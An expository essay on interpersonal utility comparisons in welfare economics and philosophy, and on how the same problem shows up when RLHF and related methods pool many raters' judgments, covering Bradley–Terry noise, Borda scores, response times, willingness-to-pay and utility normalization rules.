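# Interpersonal utility comparisons and the aggregation of human values for AI

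## Why preferences do not put people on a common scale

An interpersonal utility comparison is a judgment that one person's gain, loss or level of well-being is greater or smaller than another's. People make such judgments constantly, as when a parent decides which child needs more attention or a government taxes one group to pay for another's care. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, makes these judgments true. The dispute now also applies to AI, because a system that acts for many people, or learns from many people's judgments, will face cases in which those people want different things, and whatever it does will favour some of them over others.

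People's preferences, which show in their choices, are the obvious evidence for settling such cases. But even if we knew everyone's preferences completely, we would have only a separate utility scale for each person, and we would still not know how the scales line up.

### Utility from choices between lotteries

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected value, which is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive these numbers from a person's choices between gambles. Their theorem applies to anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle. Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion,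 does not reverse their order. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Suppose Ann faces four options, A, B, C and D. She likes A best, and she likes C and D least, with no preference between those two. We set the utility of A at 100 and the utility of C and D at 0. To find B's utility, we offer Ann a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. We raise p until she is indifferent between B and the lottery. If that happens at 5%, B's utility is 5.

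The expected-value property then follows by substitution. Ann treats B as interchangeable with a 5% chance of A, so a coin flip between A and B is worth as much to her as a 52.5% chance of A, and 52.5 is the average of A's value, 100, and B's value, 5. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows this with a similar scale for fruit.

Ann's choices do not determine the numbers 0 and 100. If we multiply all her utilities by a positive number a and add a constant b, the expected utility of every lottery changes from EU to a·EU + b, which leaves the lotteries in the same order. This change, called a positive affine transformation, also preserves the ratios between differences in utility. For Ann, the step from B up to A is 19 times the step from C up to B on any scale that represents her preferences. Her choices therefore show how strongly she wants one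 thing compared with another, but not whether she wants it more strongly than Ben does.

Let Ben be indifferent between B and C, his favourites, and between A and D, which he likes least.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sum | 100 | **105** | 100 | 0 |
| Ann, doubled | 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with Ann doubled | **200** | 110 | 100 | 0 |

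With the first set of numbers, B wins 105 to 100. Doubling Ann's numbers makes A win 200 to 110, although Ann would still make the same choices. Any factor above 100/95, or about 1.053, is enough to reverse the result. Adding 50 to each of Ann's numbers would instead raise every sum by 50 and leave the ranking unchanged. Ranking options by summed utilities therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero.

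In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes between comparing people's gains in utility and comparing their levels of utility. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total utility, needs only comparisons of gains, while a rule that favours whoever is worst off, as John Rawls's theory of justice does on one reading, needs only comparisons of levels.

### Robbins on what observation can settle

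In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), published before von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Lionel Robbins denied that any observation could supply a common unit for comparing people's satisfaction. He was criticizing a popular argument for redistribution: each extra pound matters less to a person the more that person has, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one reduces the rich man's satisfaction by less than it increases the poor man's, and the total rises. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about how a single person ranks uses of money, but held that extending it to comparisons between people had no scientific basis.

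Robbins asked his readers to imagine two disagreements. If they dispute whether a man prefers n to m, they can settle it by asking him or watching him choose. They have no such test if they dispute whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Asking both men may produce conflicting answers, neither man can look into the other's mind, and a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins thought that if a visitor from another civilisation insisted that his caste drew ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste did, one could call the claim hateful but could not refute it.

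Robbins wrote that people make these comparisons continually in daily life, and that Western democracies assume equal capacity for satisfaction when they design taxes. He was willing to accept that assumption as convenient, or as resting on ultimate values, but he added in a footnote that being told science had established his equality with his neighbour filled him "with unutterable fury". In a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of their disagreement as very slender. Both men could recommend the same tax; Robbins only wanted the value judgment behind it to be stated openly. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, notes that Robbins encouraged economists to think long and widely about ethics, so long as they did not present the results as economics.

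His argument is weaker than the affine-transformation argument in one respect. It rests on the privacy of experience, which would equally count against concluding that a groaning stranger is in pain. Harsanyi similarly objects that poor access to other minds makes comparisons unreliable, especially across cultures, but not meaningless. That reply works if satisfaction is a real magnitude and behaviour is imperfect evidence of it. It helps less if "utility" means only the numbers that represent a person's choices, because then there is no further magnitude to be wrong about.

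### Arrow's theorem and the information it leaves out

Robbins's criticisms encouraged economists to work with each person's ranking alone. But in 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers x to y, society does too; the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two; and no one person's preferences always prevail. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If three voters rank the options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

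A ranking records that Ann prefers A to B but not by how much. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that adding this information does not help if utilities remain incomparable between people. This is because each person's utilities can be separately rescaled by an affine transformation. Suppose Ann's utilities for x and y are 5 and 3. Multiplying by 49.5 and subtracting 147.5 turns them into 100 and 1. Other transformations can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. A rule that looks only at x and y, and ignores arbitrary choices of scale, can therefore use only who prefers which, as in Arrow's theorem. Rules for rescaling utilities avoid this problem by letting other options, such as each person's best and worst, affect how x compares with y.

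Assuming that utilities can be compared between people is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) defines each comparability assumption by the changes of scale that must not alter the social ranking. Under unit comparability, these changes may add a different constant to each person's utilities but must multiply everyone's by the same factor. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that this assumption is enough to rank outcomes by the sum of utilities, and that the sum is the only rule compatible with it that also satisfies impartiality between people and a few conditions close to Arrow's.

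A case with two people shows why. One option gives Ann 70 and Ben 10, and another gives Ann 30 and Ben 50, so both add up to 80. Since zero points carry no information, we can subtract 30 from all of Ann's numbers and 10 from all of Ben's without changing the ranking. The options become (40, 0) and (0, 40). They differ only in who gets the 40, so an impartial rule must call them equally good. The same reasoning applies to any two options with equal sums. Because a gain to one person that leaves nobody worse off counts as an improvement, an option with a larger sum is better.

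Without the common unit, the same reasoning leads to a contradiction. If doubling Ann's numbers alone made no difference, (80, 0) would also have to tie with (0, 40), and hence with (40, 0), which is worse for Ann and no better for Ben. D'Aspremont and Gevers explain what a common unit would allow, but not how to find one.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its free weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a sum from assumptions that make no mention of a unit. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility conditions. The preferences of society, or of a moral observer, satisfy them too. And if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Then social preferences maximize the expected value of

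W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ is person i's utility function and wᵢ a fixed weight. If society must also prefer any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

The additive form comes from the way lotteries combine. Suppose Ann and Ben could each win a holiday and care only about their own. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both go or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them goes. Each has a one-half chance either way, so both are indifferent between the lotteries and, by unanimity, society must be too. Therefore W(both) + W(neither) = W(Ann only) + W(Ben only), and with W(neither) set at 0, the value of sending both is the sum of the two separate values. An egalitarian may object that Ann and Ben are certain to fare equally in the first lottery and unequally in the second. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of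 the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists concern for equality among the principled reasons for rejecting this use of unanimity.

Even if all of Harsanyi's assumptions hold, they do not determine the weights. Multiplying Ann's utilities by c and dividing her weight by c leaves the product unchanged: (w/c)·(c·u) = w·u. With Ann's numbers doubled and her weight halved, the table still gives 100 for A and 105 for B. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the units. One can always choose units that make every weight equal to 1, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, but this only moves the choice from the weights to the scales. Karni and Weymark (2024) add conditions to Harsanyi's to single out one rescaling rule.

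A related gap is that Harsanyi's proof uses a single set of individual preferences, so it does not require the weights to stay the same if those preferences change. Mongin (1994) quotes Sen's complaint about this and responds by proving a version of the theorem that covers many sets of preferences at once.

Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem involves interpersonal comparisons at all. John Broome held that Harsanyi presupposed them, while Richard Jeffrey held that one can derive them from the result, given a social ranking that people judge fair. Harsanyi himself said that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* making them, much as a rational gambler acts as if assigning probabilities. This reading matters most for machines. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates the theorem for an AI that serves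 many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.) If such an AI meets the axioms, it maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities for some set of weights. Those weights set a rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Ben's, whether or not the AI's designers meant to choose one.

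Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the weights. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes how a person ranks lotteries, but utilitarians want to add up well-being, and nothing in the theorem shows that the two rise in proportion. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.47, while a pair with 10 and 0 has about 3.16. Adding utilities favours the equal outcome, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. The resulting view gives priority to the worse off, so it is not utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount how the result was first acclaimed as pathbreaking, then came to be seen as of doubtful relevance to ethics because of Sen's criticism.

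Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning until decision theory supplied one. On that view, measuring well-being by choices under risk is a legitimate way to make a vague word precise, and the dispute is semantic. But she accepts the separate objection that the weights on different people's utilities are left free. So even on the reading most favourable to Harsanyi, Ann's and Ben's preferences do not put them on a common scale.

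### Preferences over being someone else

To set the weights, Harsanyi used an observer who imagines being each person in turn, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. The observer can judge whether being Ann under option A is better than being Ben under option B. Philosophers call these judgments extended preferences. If the observer has an equal chance of becoming Ann or Ben, the expected utility of an option x is ½V(x, Ann) + ½V(x, Ben). V is the observer's utility function over pairs of an option and a person, and both terms share a unit because the same observer makes all the comparisons.

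That helps only if different observers share the same V. Harsanyi argued that they fundamentally do. People's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experience. If R lists all those causes as personal characteristics, one set of psychological laws gives the utility V(A, R) that anyone with characteristics R would get in position A. He admitted that nobody knows these laws well, so each observer must use a rough personal estimate of V. In his view, two observers who disagree are making different estimates of the same quantity.

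Broome objected that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Even if the laws predict that anyone with Ann's characteristics would choose A over B, two observers with different characteristics may disagree about whether being Ann is better than being Ben. One may value Ann's scholarly life more, and the other Ben's sociable one. Each observer must respect Ann's preferences when imagining being Ann, and Ben's when imagining being Ben, but this fixes Ann's part of V and Ben's part each only up to a positive affine transformation. In the table, an observer who uses the original numbers favours B and one who doubles Ann's part favours A, yet both predict every choice that Ann and Ben would make.

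Harsanyi can answer that V measures satisfaction rather than just summarizing choices, and that at most one of the two observers has measured it correctly. His answer depends on there being a fact about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, which he and Robbins had disagreed about from the start.

### Where no comparison is needed

Some options are better than others whatever scale is used for each person. In the table, B is better than C for Ann and no worse for Ben, and multiplying either person's numbers by a positive constant doesn't change that. A and B are both better than D in the same way. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. According to Scarantino, the "New Welfare Economics" that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks launched in 1939 tried to do without interpersonal comparisons, as Robbins had urged. They proposed a compensation test, under which a policy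 passes if the winners could pay the losers enough to make up for their losses and still come out ahead. If the winners do pay, no one ends up worse off and no comparison is needed. If they don't, some people are worse off, and approving the policy anyway means weighing their loss against the others' gain, with money as the unit.

Unanimity settles C and D, which nobody disputed, but does not decide between A and B. It also becomes rarer as more people have a say. If ten people's preferences between two options were as independent as coin flips, all ten would agree about one time in 512. Real preferences overlap more than that, but the cases that reach a tax authority or the designer of a widely used AI system tend to be those where people disagree. A policy of acting only on unanimous improvements also favors one side of the conflict, because anyone who prefers things as they are can block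 any change.

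## Combining raters' choices to train a language model

Developers of language models meet this kind of disagreement when they train on human judgments. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. Human raters see two of its responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

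To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If u is a rater's utility function, the chance that the rater chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

If two responses have the same score, a rater is equally likely to choose either. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means inferring scores from raters' choices, so a response chosen 73% of the time gets a score 1 point higher than the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared standard.

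### The comparison hidden in the noise

The formula describes a rater who judges each option with some random error and picks whichever seems better at the time. If g is the utility of x minus that of the other option, and s is the size of the error, the chance of choosing x is 1 / (1 + e^−(g/s)). This chance depends only on the ratio g/s.

| | Utility gap g | Noise s | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
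| Ann | 10 | 10 | 73% |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Ann has ten times as much at stake as Ben, but a million choices from each would look the same. The usual formula sets s to 1 for everyone, which implies that Ann and Ben care equally. This interpersonal comparison comes from the modelling convention rather than the data.

Computer scientists and economists tend to start with different assumptions about whether different people's utilities can be compared. In the Harvard course slides *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Kopec and Wang contrast a computer-science paper that calls the existence of comparable utilities "rarely disputed" with an economist's statement that comparing them is "scientifically impossible".

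### Just noticeable differences as a unit

Equal noise has a serious defence. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give the proposal a modern form. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, although enough grains make an obvious difference. So a person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds some threshold δ. Doubling all of a person's utilities also doubles δ, so the number of thresholds between two options stays the same. Ordinary choices therefore supply a unit that does not depend on the scale.

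Under their main assumption, Consistency, if a change affects only one person, society prefers it when that person does and is indifferent when that person cannot tell the difference. From this they prove that society ranks outcomes by the sum of uᵢ/δᵢ, at least among outcomes that lie a whole number of thresholds apart for each person. A person with a smaller threshold δᵢ therefore gets a larger weight.

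Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater detects a utility gap g that often when g/s is ln 3, or about 1.1, where s is the rater's noise. Giving every rater the same noise therefore counts everyone's just noticeable differences equally.

The results often match common moral views. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the parking space, while a healthy one may not. A starving person notices the bread a dollar buys, but someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice the dollar. Still, the equal weighting of people comes from the Consistency assumption. If society barely notices a change that Ann barely notices, and the same holds for Ben, then Ann's smallest step must count as much as Ben's. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge this implicit comparison and call the principle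 "one person, one jnd". We can observe how many steps separate two options for each person, which is more than Robbins allowed, but we can't observe that the steps matter equally.

Sensitivity also looks like the wrong measure in some cases. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine dividing a fine wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur detects many more differences between the wines, so the rule gives the connoisseur the fine wine, perhaps as a reward for having been rich enough to learn about wine. Argenziano and Gilboa answer that the layperson could learn too, and that a sum over several periods can favour giving the layperson some of the fine wine now.

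That answer does not help much with raters, whose choices may be noisy because they lack knowledge or take little care. Suppose a doctor and a patient compare two pieces of medical advice, one of which would do the same harm to either of them. The doctor picks the safe advice 95% of the time and the patient 60%. If we assume their choices are equally noisy, the formula gives the doctor a utility gap of 2.94 and the patient one of 0.41, as if the doctor had about seven times as much at stake. Likewise, a rater who clicks carelessly would seem not to mind which response wins.

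### What the pooled reward measures

Even when raters disagree, training fits a single reward model to all their choices. Halpern and colleagues show that this model ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to score every response separately. Fitting adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. A higher reward means a higher predicted share, so the response that wins more often gets the higher reward.

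A Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y, and raters always pick the response they prefer. If the pool also includes Z, a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse, X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and Z. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, which averages 70%. Adding Z therefore puts Y ahead of X, even though no rater's preference between X and Y has changed. This breaks Arrow's condition that only people's rankings of X and Y should decide between them.

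The Borda score also barely reflects how much anyone gains or loses. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population with two types of people. Suppose an option gives 70% of them a gain of 1 over the alternative and the other 30% a loss of 10. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. The majority choose the option 73% of the time and the minority almost never, so its overall share is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005, or about 51%. The reward model therefore scores it about 0.05 above the alternative. Raising the minority's loss to 1,000 would barely change that score, because they already reject the option nearly every time.

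Later training can enlarge a small error like this one. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for the fully trained model, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward divided by the weight of the drift penalty. If the original model picked the harmful option half the time and the weight is 0.02, the trained model picks it about 91% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general result, which assumes that utilities are linear in the responses' features and that the differences between compared responses are normally distributed. The pooled reward is then proportional to a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across comparisons, where p is the rater's chance of choosing the first response. This quantity is 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 when the rater is 99% sure,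 so confident raters count for less than they would in a plain average of utilities. They also say that pooling ignores the most confident raters altogether, but their formula does not imply this. For very strong preferences, the weight shrinks about as fast as the preference grows, so a rater's influence levels off, as the minority's does in the example.

Whether this discount is a mistake depends on the noise in people's choices. Suppose the minority lose 1 instead of 10, but their noise is 0.1 while everyone else's is 1. Their effect divided by their noise is still −1/0.1 = −10, so they make the same choices as before. But the average effect is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the pooled reward has the right sign. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether the 30% lose a lot or choose with little noise.

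As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which trains the reward model only to predict which response most raters choose. It ranks responses by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the test did not require this symmetry. It would not help in the two-type example, where the differences are lopsided and a slight majority of choices favour the harmful option.

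### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad such errors can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 4 means that some population gets only a quarter of the average utility it could have had. They assume that raters have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a "temperature" β. This β is 1/s in the notation above, so a higher β means less noise. At β = 5, a rater picks the best possible response over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time.

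The paper compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward model. Nash learning looks for a mixture of responses that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture. The bounds below assume unlimited data.

| Method | Free to move away from the original model | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β, and unlimited for some ways of sampling pairs |
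| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per rater | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

Nash learning therefore does as well in the worst case as any method can with one comparison per rater, but this guarantee is still weak. At β = 5 the exact lower bound is about 2.5, so every such method gives some population at most about 40% of the best achievable average.

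The two-type example shows why some loss is unavoidable. A different population in which everyone gained about 0.05 from the option would also choose it 51% of the time, though the average effect in the two-type population is −2.3. If each rater answers only once, no method can distinguish the two populations.

These bounds assume that everyone's utilities are on a common scale. Gölz and colleagues can define the best average utility because they keep everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and give everyone the same β. If β could differ between people, the same choices would also fit a population in which one group has a hundredth as much at stake and chooses with correspondingly less noise, and a different response might then have the highest average utility.

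Asking each rater many questions would reveal that rater's g/s, but not g. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that collecting each person's preferences leaves open how to combine them. Their framework maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem. It assumes that everyone has the same choice noise and that the weights are given. They also study rules that count only which response each person prefers, so that nobody can gain by exaggerating. These rules don't require estimating how strong each preference is, but they let a mild preference cancel a strong one.

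### Response times

People often decide faster when one option is much better for them. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate how strong a preference is. They assume that a rater's evidence starts at 0 and moves at random, with an average drift v equal to the utility gap between the options. The rater chooses one option when the evidence reaches a boundary b, and the other when it reaches −b. The chance of choosing the first option is 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)), so choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. A rater might choose consistently because they have a strong preference or because they wait for more evidence. Response times distinguish the two, because a rater with a strong preference decides faster than one who waits for more evidence.

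Echenique and colleagues prove that if all raters share the same boundary, choices and response times together recover the average drift, even with one choice from each anonymous rater. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 participants, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of between a day and a year, not between model outputs. The target was the average of the preferences estimated for each participant separately. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 means the same direction. The choice-only estimate was also close, levelling off at 0.993 to 0.994. Because the target came from Bradley–Terry estimates of each person's choices, the test could not show whether those estimates were comparable between people.

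As before, the model does not fix the unit of utility. The evidence at time t is vt + cB(t), where B is standard random motion and c is the size of the rater's noise. If v, b and c are all multiplied by 10, every point on the path is ten times as far from 0, but so are the boundaries, and the path reaches the same boundary at the same moment. Ann, with ten times Ben's utility gap, boundary and noise, would match Ben in every choice and response time. Echenique and colleagues rule this out by setting c to 1 for everyone. Response times can thus distinguish strong preference from caution, but comparing people now requires assuming that their evidence is equally noisy.

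The method also assumes that all raters share the same boundary, and an appendix to the paper examines what happens when they don't. With one observation per rater, nobody can learn each person's boundary, and the estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population. The method would then tend to treat a careful rater's slow answers as signs of a weak preference. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observed group, such as raters who did the same type of task. This helps with differences between groups, but not within them.

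### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters directly how much the difference between two responses mattered. Five raters made over 25,000 judgments, each time stating the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better response. The method was meant to fix a problem that arises even with a single rater. A response that corrects a typo and one that corrects dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important.

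The payments helped for that purpose. In one experiment, raters compared two models that differed on three prompts. Training on payments favoured the model they preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the whole dataset, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% with choices alone. When each comparison was weighted by its stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment-trained model did worse on style, as one would expect if it gave priority to larger improvements.

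Comparing payments between raters is harder. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by that rater's standard deviation, a form of variance normalization. Suppose Ann would pay $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements, and Ben would pay $10, $20 and $30. The division makes their numbers identical, whether Ben would pay more because he is richer or because he cares ten times as much. Whitfill and Slocum justify this on the grounds that multiplying a reward function by a constant leaves the preferences unchanged. That holds for one person, but rescaling one rater's utilities within a pool can change which response wins, as doubling Ann's did earlier. This problem matters less for their stated aim, since they say they are optimizing the developer's preference and do not face a social choice problem.

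One could instead leave the payments in dollars. Caradonna and Raines (2026) show in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that for this to give a common unit, each person's utility must be the amount of money plus a separate term for everything else, so that an extra dollar adds the same amount however much the person already has. Whitfill and Slocum also assume this. The assumption fits poorly when people have very different incomes, because a dollar may buy one person a needed meal and go unnoticed by another. Caradonna and Raines see little justification for comparing people by money measures without some such assumption. Even with it, they claim only that a planner can justifiably use the common scale, not that equal amounts of money make people equally happy.

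### Calibrating each rater

Some datasets contain numerical ratings, and raters use the scale in different ways. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this by fitting an offset and a slope for each rater. The offset measures whether someone rates high or low in general, and the slope measures how far their ratings move when the reward model's score changes. For people with few ratings, the method pulls both numbers towards the population average. On 0-to-100 ratings from 1,394 raters, it reduced prediction error by 8.58% compared with using a single slope and offset for everyone. The share of pairs it ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%, because stretching or shifting one person's scale does not change that person's ranking.

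Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. But an offset, like a zero point, doesn't affect which response has the highest total. Only the slopes affect whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss, and a slope can be interpreted in two ways.

Suppose Ann rates X 40 points above Y, while Ben rates Y 20 points above X. On the raw ratings, X wins by 20. Now suppose Ann's slope is 4 and Ben's is 1. If Ann only spreads her numbers more widely, we should divide her 40 points by 4, and Y wins by 10. If she feels the differences four times as strongly, dividing by 4 removes a difference in strength of feeling that the sum should include. Raj's method predicts both people's ratings equally well under either explanation. Raj finds that the differences in slope are mostly lasting differences between raters, not random error,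 but a lasting difference could come from either a habit of using extreme numbers or stronger feelings.

For some of their data, Whitfill and Slocum set the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asked raters to value the others relative to it. This puts Ann and Ben on a common scale only if the reference improvement matters equally to both of them.

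## Adding up normalized utilities to direct an AI

Training on raters' choices leaves the comparison between people to a modelling convention. Designers could instead choose the comparison openly. Suppose an AI already knows everyone's utility function, and its designers tell it to pick the option x that maximizes

u₁(x)/s₁ + u₂(x)/s₂ + … + uₙ(x)/sₙ,

where sᵢ measures how much person i's utilities vary across the available options. Doubling all of Ann's numbers also doubles her s, so it has no effect on the sum. In Harsanyi's terms, each person's weight is 1/sᵢ.

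Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) compares several definitions of s. It is mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and gives each theory its own utility function, but the formula is the same when the functions belong to different people. The two main candidates for s are the range and the standard deviation of a person's utilities.

### The 0–1 rule

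Relative utilitarianism divides each person's utilities by their range, the distance from that person's worst option to their best. We can then set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ann's utilities for A, B, C and D become 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 1, 1 and 0. B has the highest total, 1.05, against 1 for A.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that adding up people's utilities, each normalized to run from 0 to 1, is the only rule for preferences over lotteries that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's axioms. Like the Borda score, this rule lets other options affect how society ranks two options. Dhillon and Mertens regard this as unavoidable for anyone who wants to compare people based on their preferences. We can tell how strongly Ann prefers A to B only by seeing how she ranks both against something else.

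Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference as a difference in the probability of getting one's best option rather than one's worst. Ann considers B as good as a 5% chance of A and a 95% chance of C, so her preference for B over C has a strength of 0.05. The new axiom, Impartiality, requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

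For Ann and Ben, this is enough to fix the weights. Let the first lottery be a coin flip between B and D, and let the second give C with a probability of 52.5% and D otherwise. Ann prefers the first by 0.025, since only B is worth anything to her. Ben values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.525, so he prefers the second by 0.025. Impartiality makes society indifferent between the two lotteries, so 0.025 times Ann's weight must equal 0.025 times Ben's, which makes their weights equal.

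Weymark had earlier helped develop the objection that utilities derived from lotteries need not be proportional to well-being. Karni and Weymark answer it with the moral judgment that their measure is the right one for social decisions. Following Robbins, they treat people as equally capable of well-being on ethical grounds, even if in fact they are not. If Ben could enjoy life far more than Ann, they would give the difference no weight. They call their arguments for this particular measure contentious. Their theorem shows which rule follows from a certain idea of equal treatment. Someone who thinks a greater capacity for well-being should count can reject that idea.

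### Variance normalization

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a different answer. The standard deviation of Ann's four utilities is about 42.6, and that of Ben's is 50. A scores 100/42.6, or about 2.35, and B scores 5/42.6 + 100/50, or about 2.12, so A wins. As before, A beats B whenever we scale Ann's numbers up by a factor of more than about 1.053 relative to Ben's. Variance normalization scales them up by a factor of about 1.17, while the 0–1 rule leaves both scales unchanged.

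Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend this rule as the best way to give everyone an "equal say". They treat a person's list of utilities as a point in space and measure that person's say by its distance from the nearest flat utility function, which assigns the same number to every option. They measure from a flat function because someone who has one has no influence on which option gets the highest total. Ann's nearest flat function assigns 26.25 to every option, so her distance is √(73.75² + 21.25² + 26.25² + 26.25²), or about 85. Ben's distance is 100. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone's utilities the same standard deviation gives everyone an equal say by this measure.

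The result depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead define distance as the largest gap on any single option, the same argument leads to the 0–1 rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this and grant that straight-line distance is not obviously correct.

Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how much weight each person's utility function will receive, and we slightly increase the weight on Ann's. This will occasionally change the decision in her favour. On this account, people have an equal say if such an increase brings each of them the same expected gain on the normalized scale. Only variance normalization meets this condition. If we count only how often the decision changes, and not how much the person gains, the argument supports a third rule, which equalizes the average gap in utility between two randomly chosen options.

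They object to the 0–1 rule with the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On her form of utilitarianism, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The 0–1 rule makes lying as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

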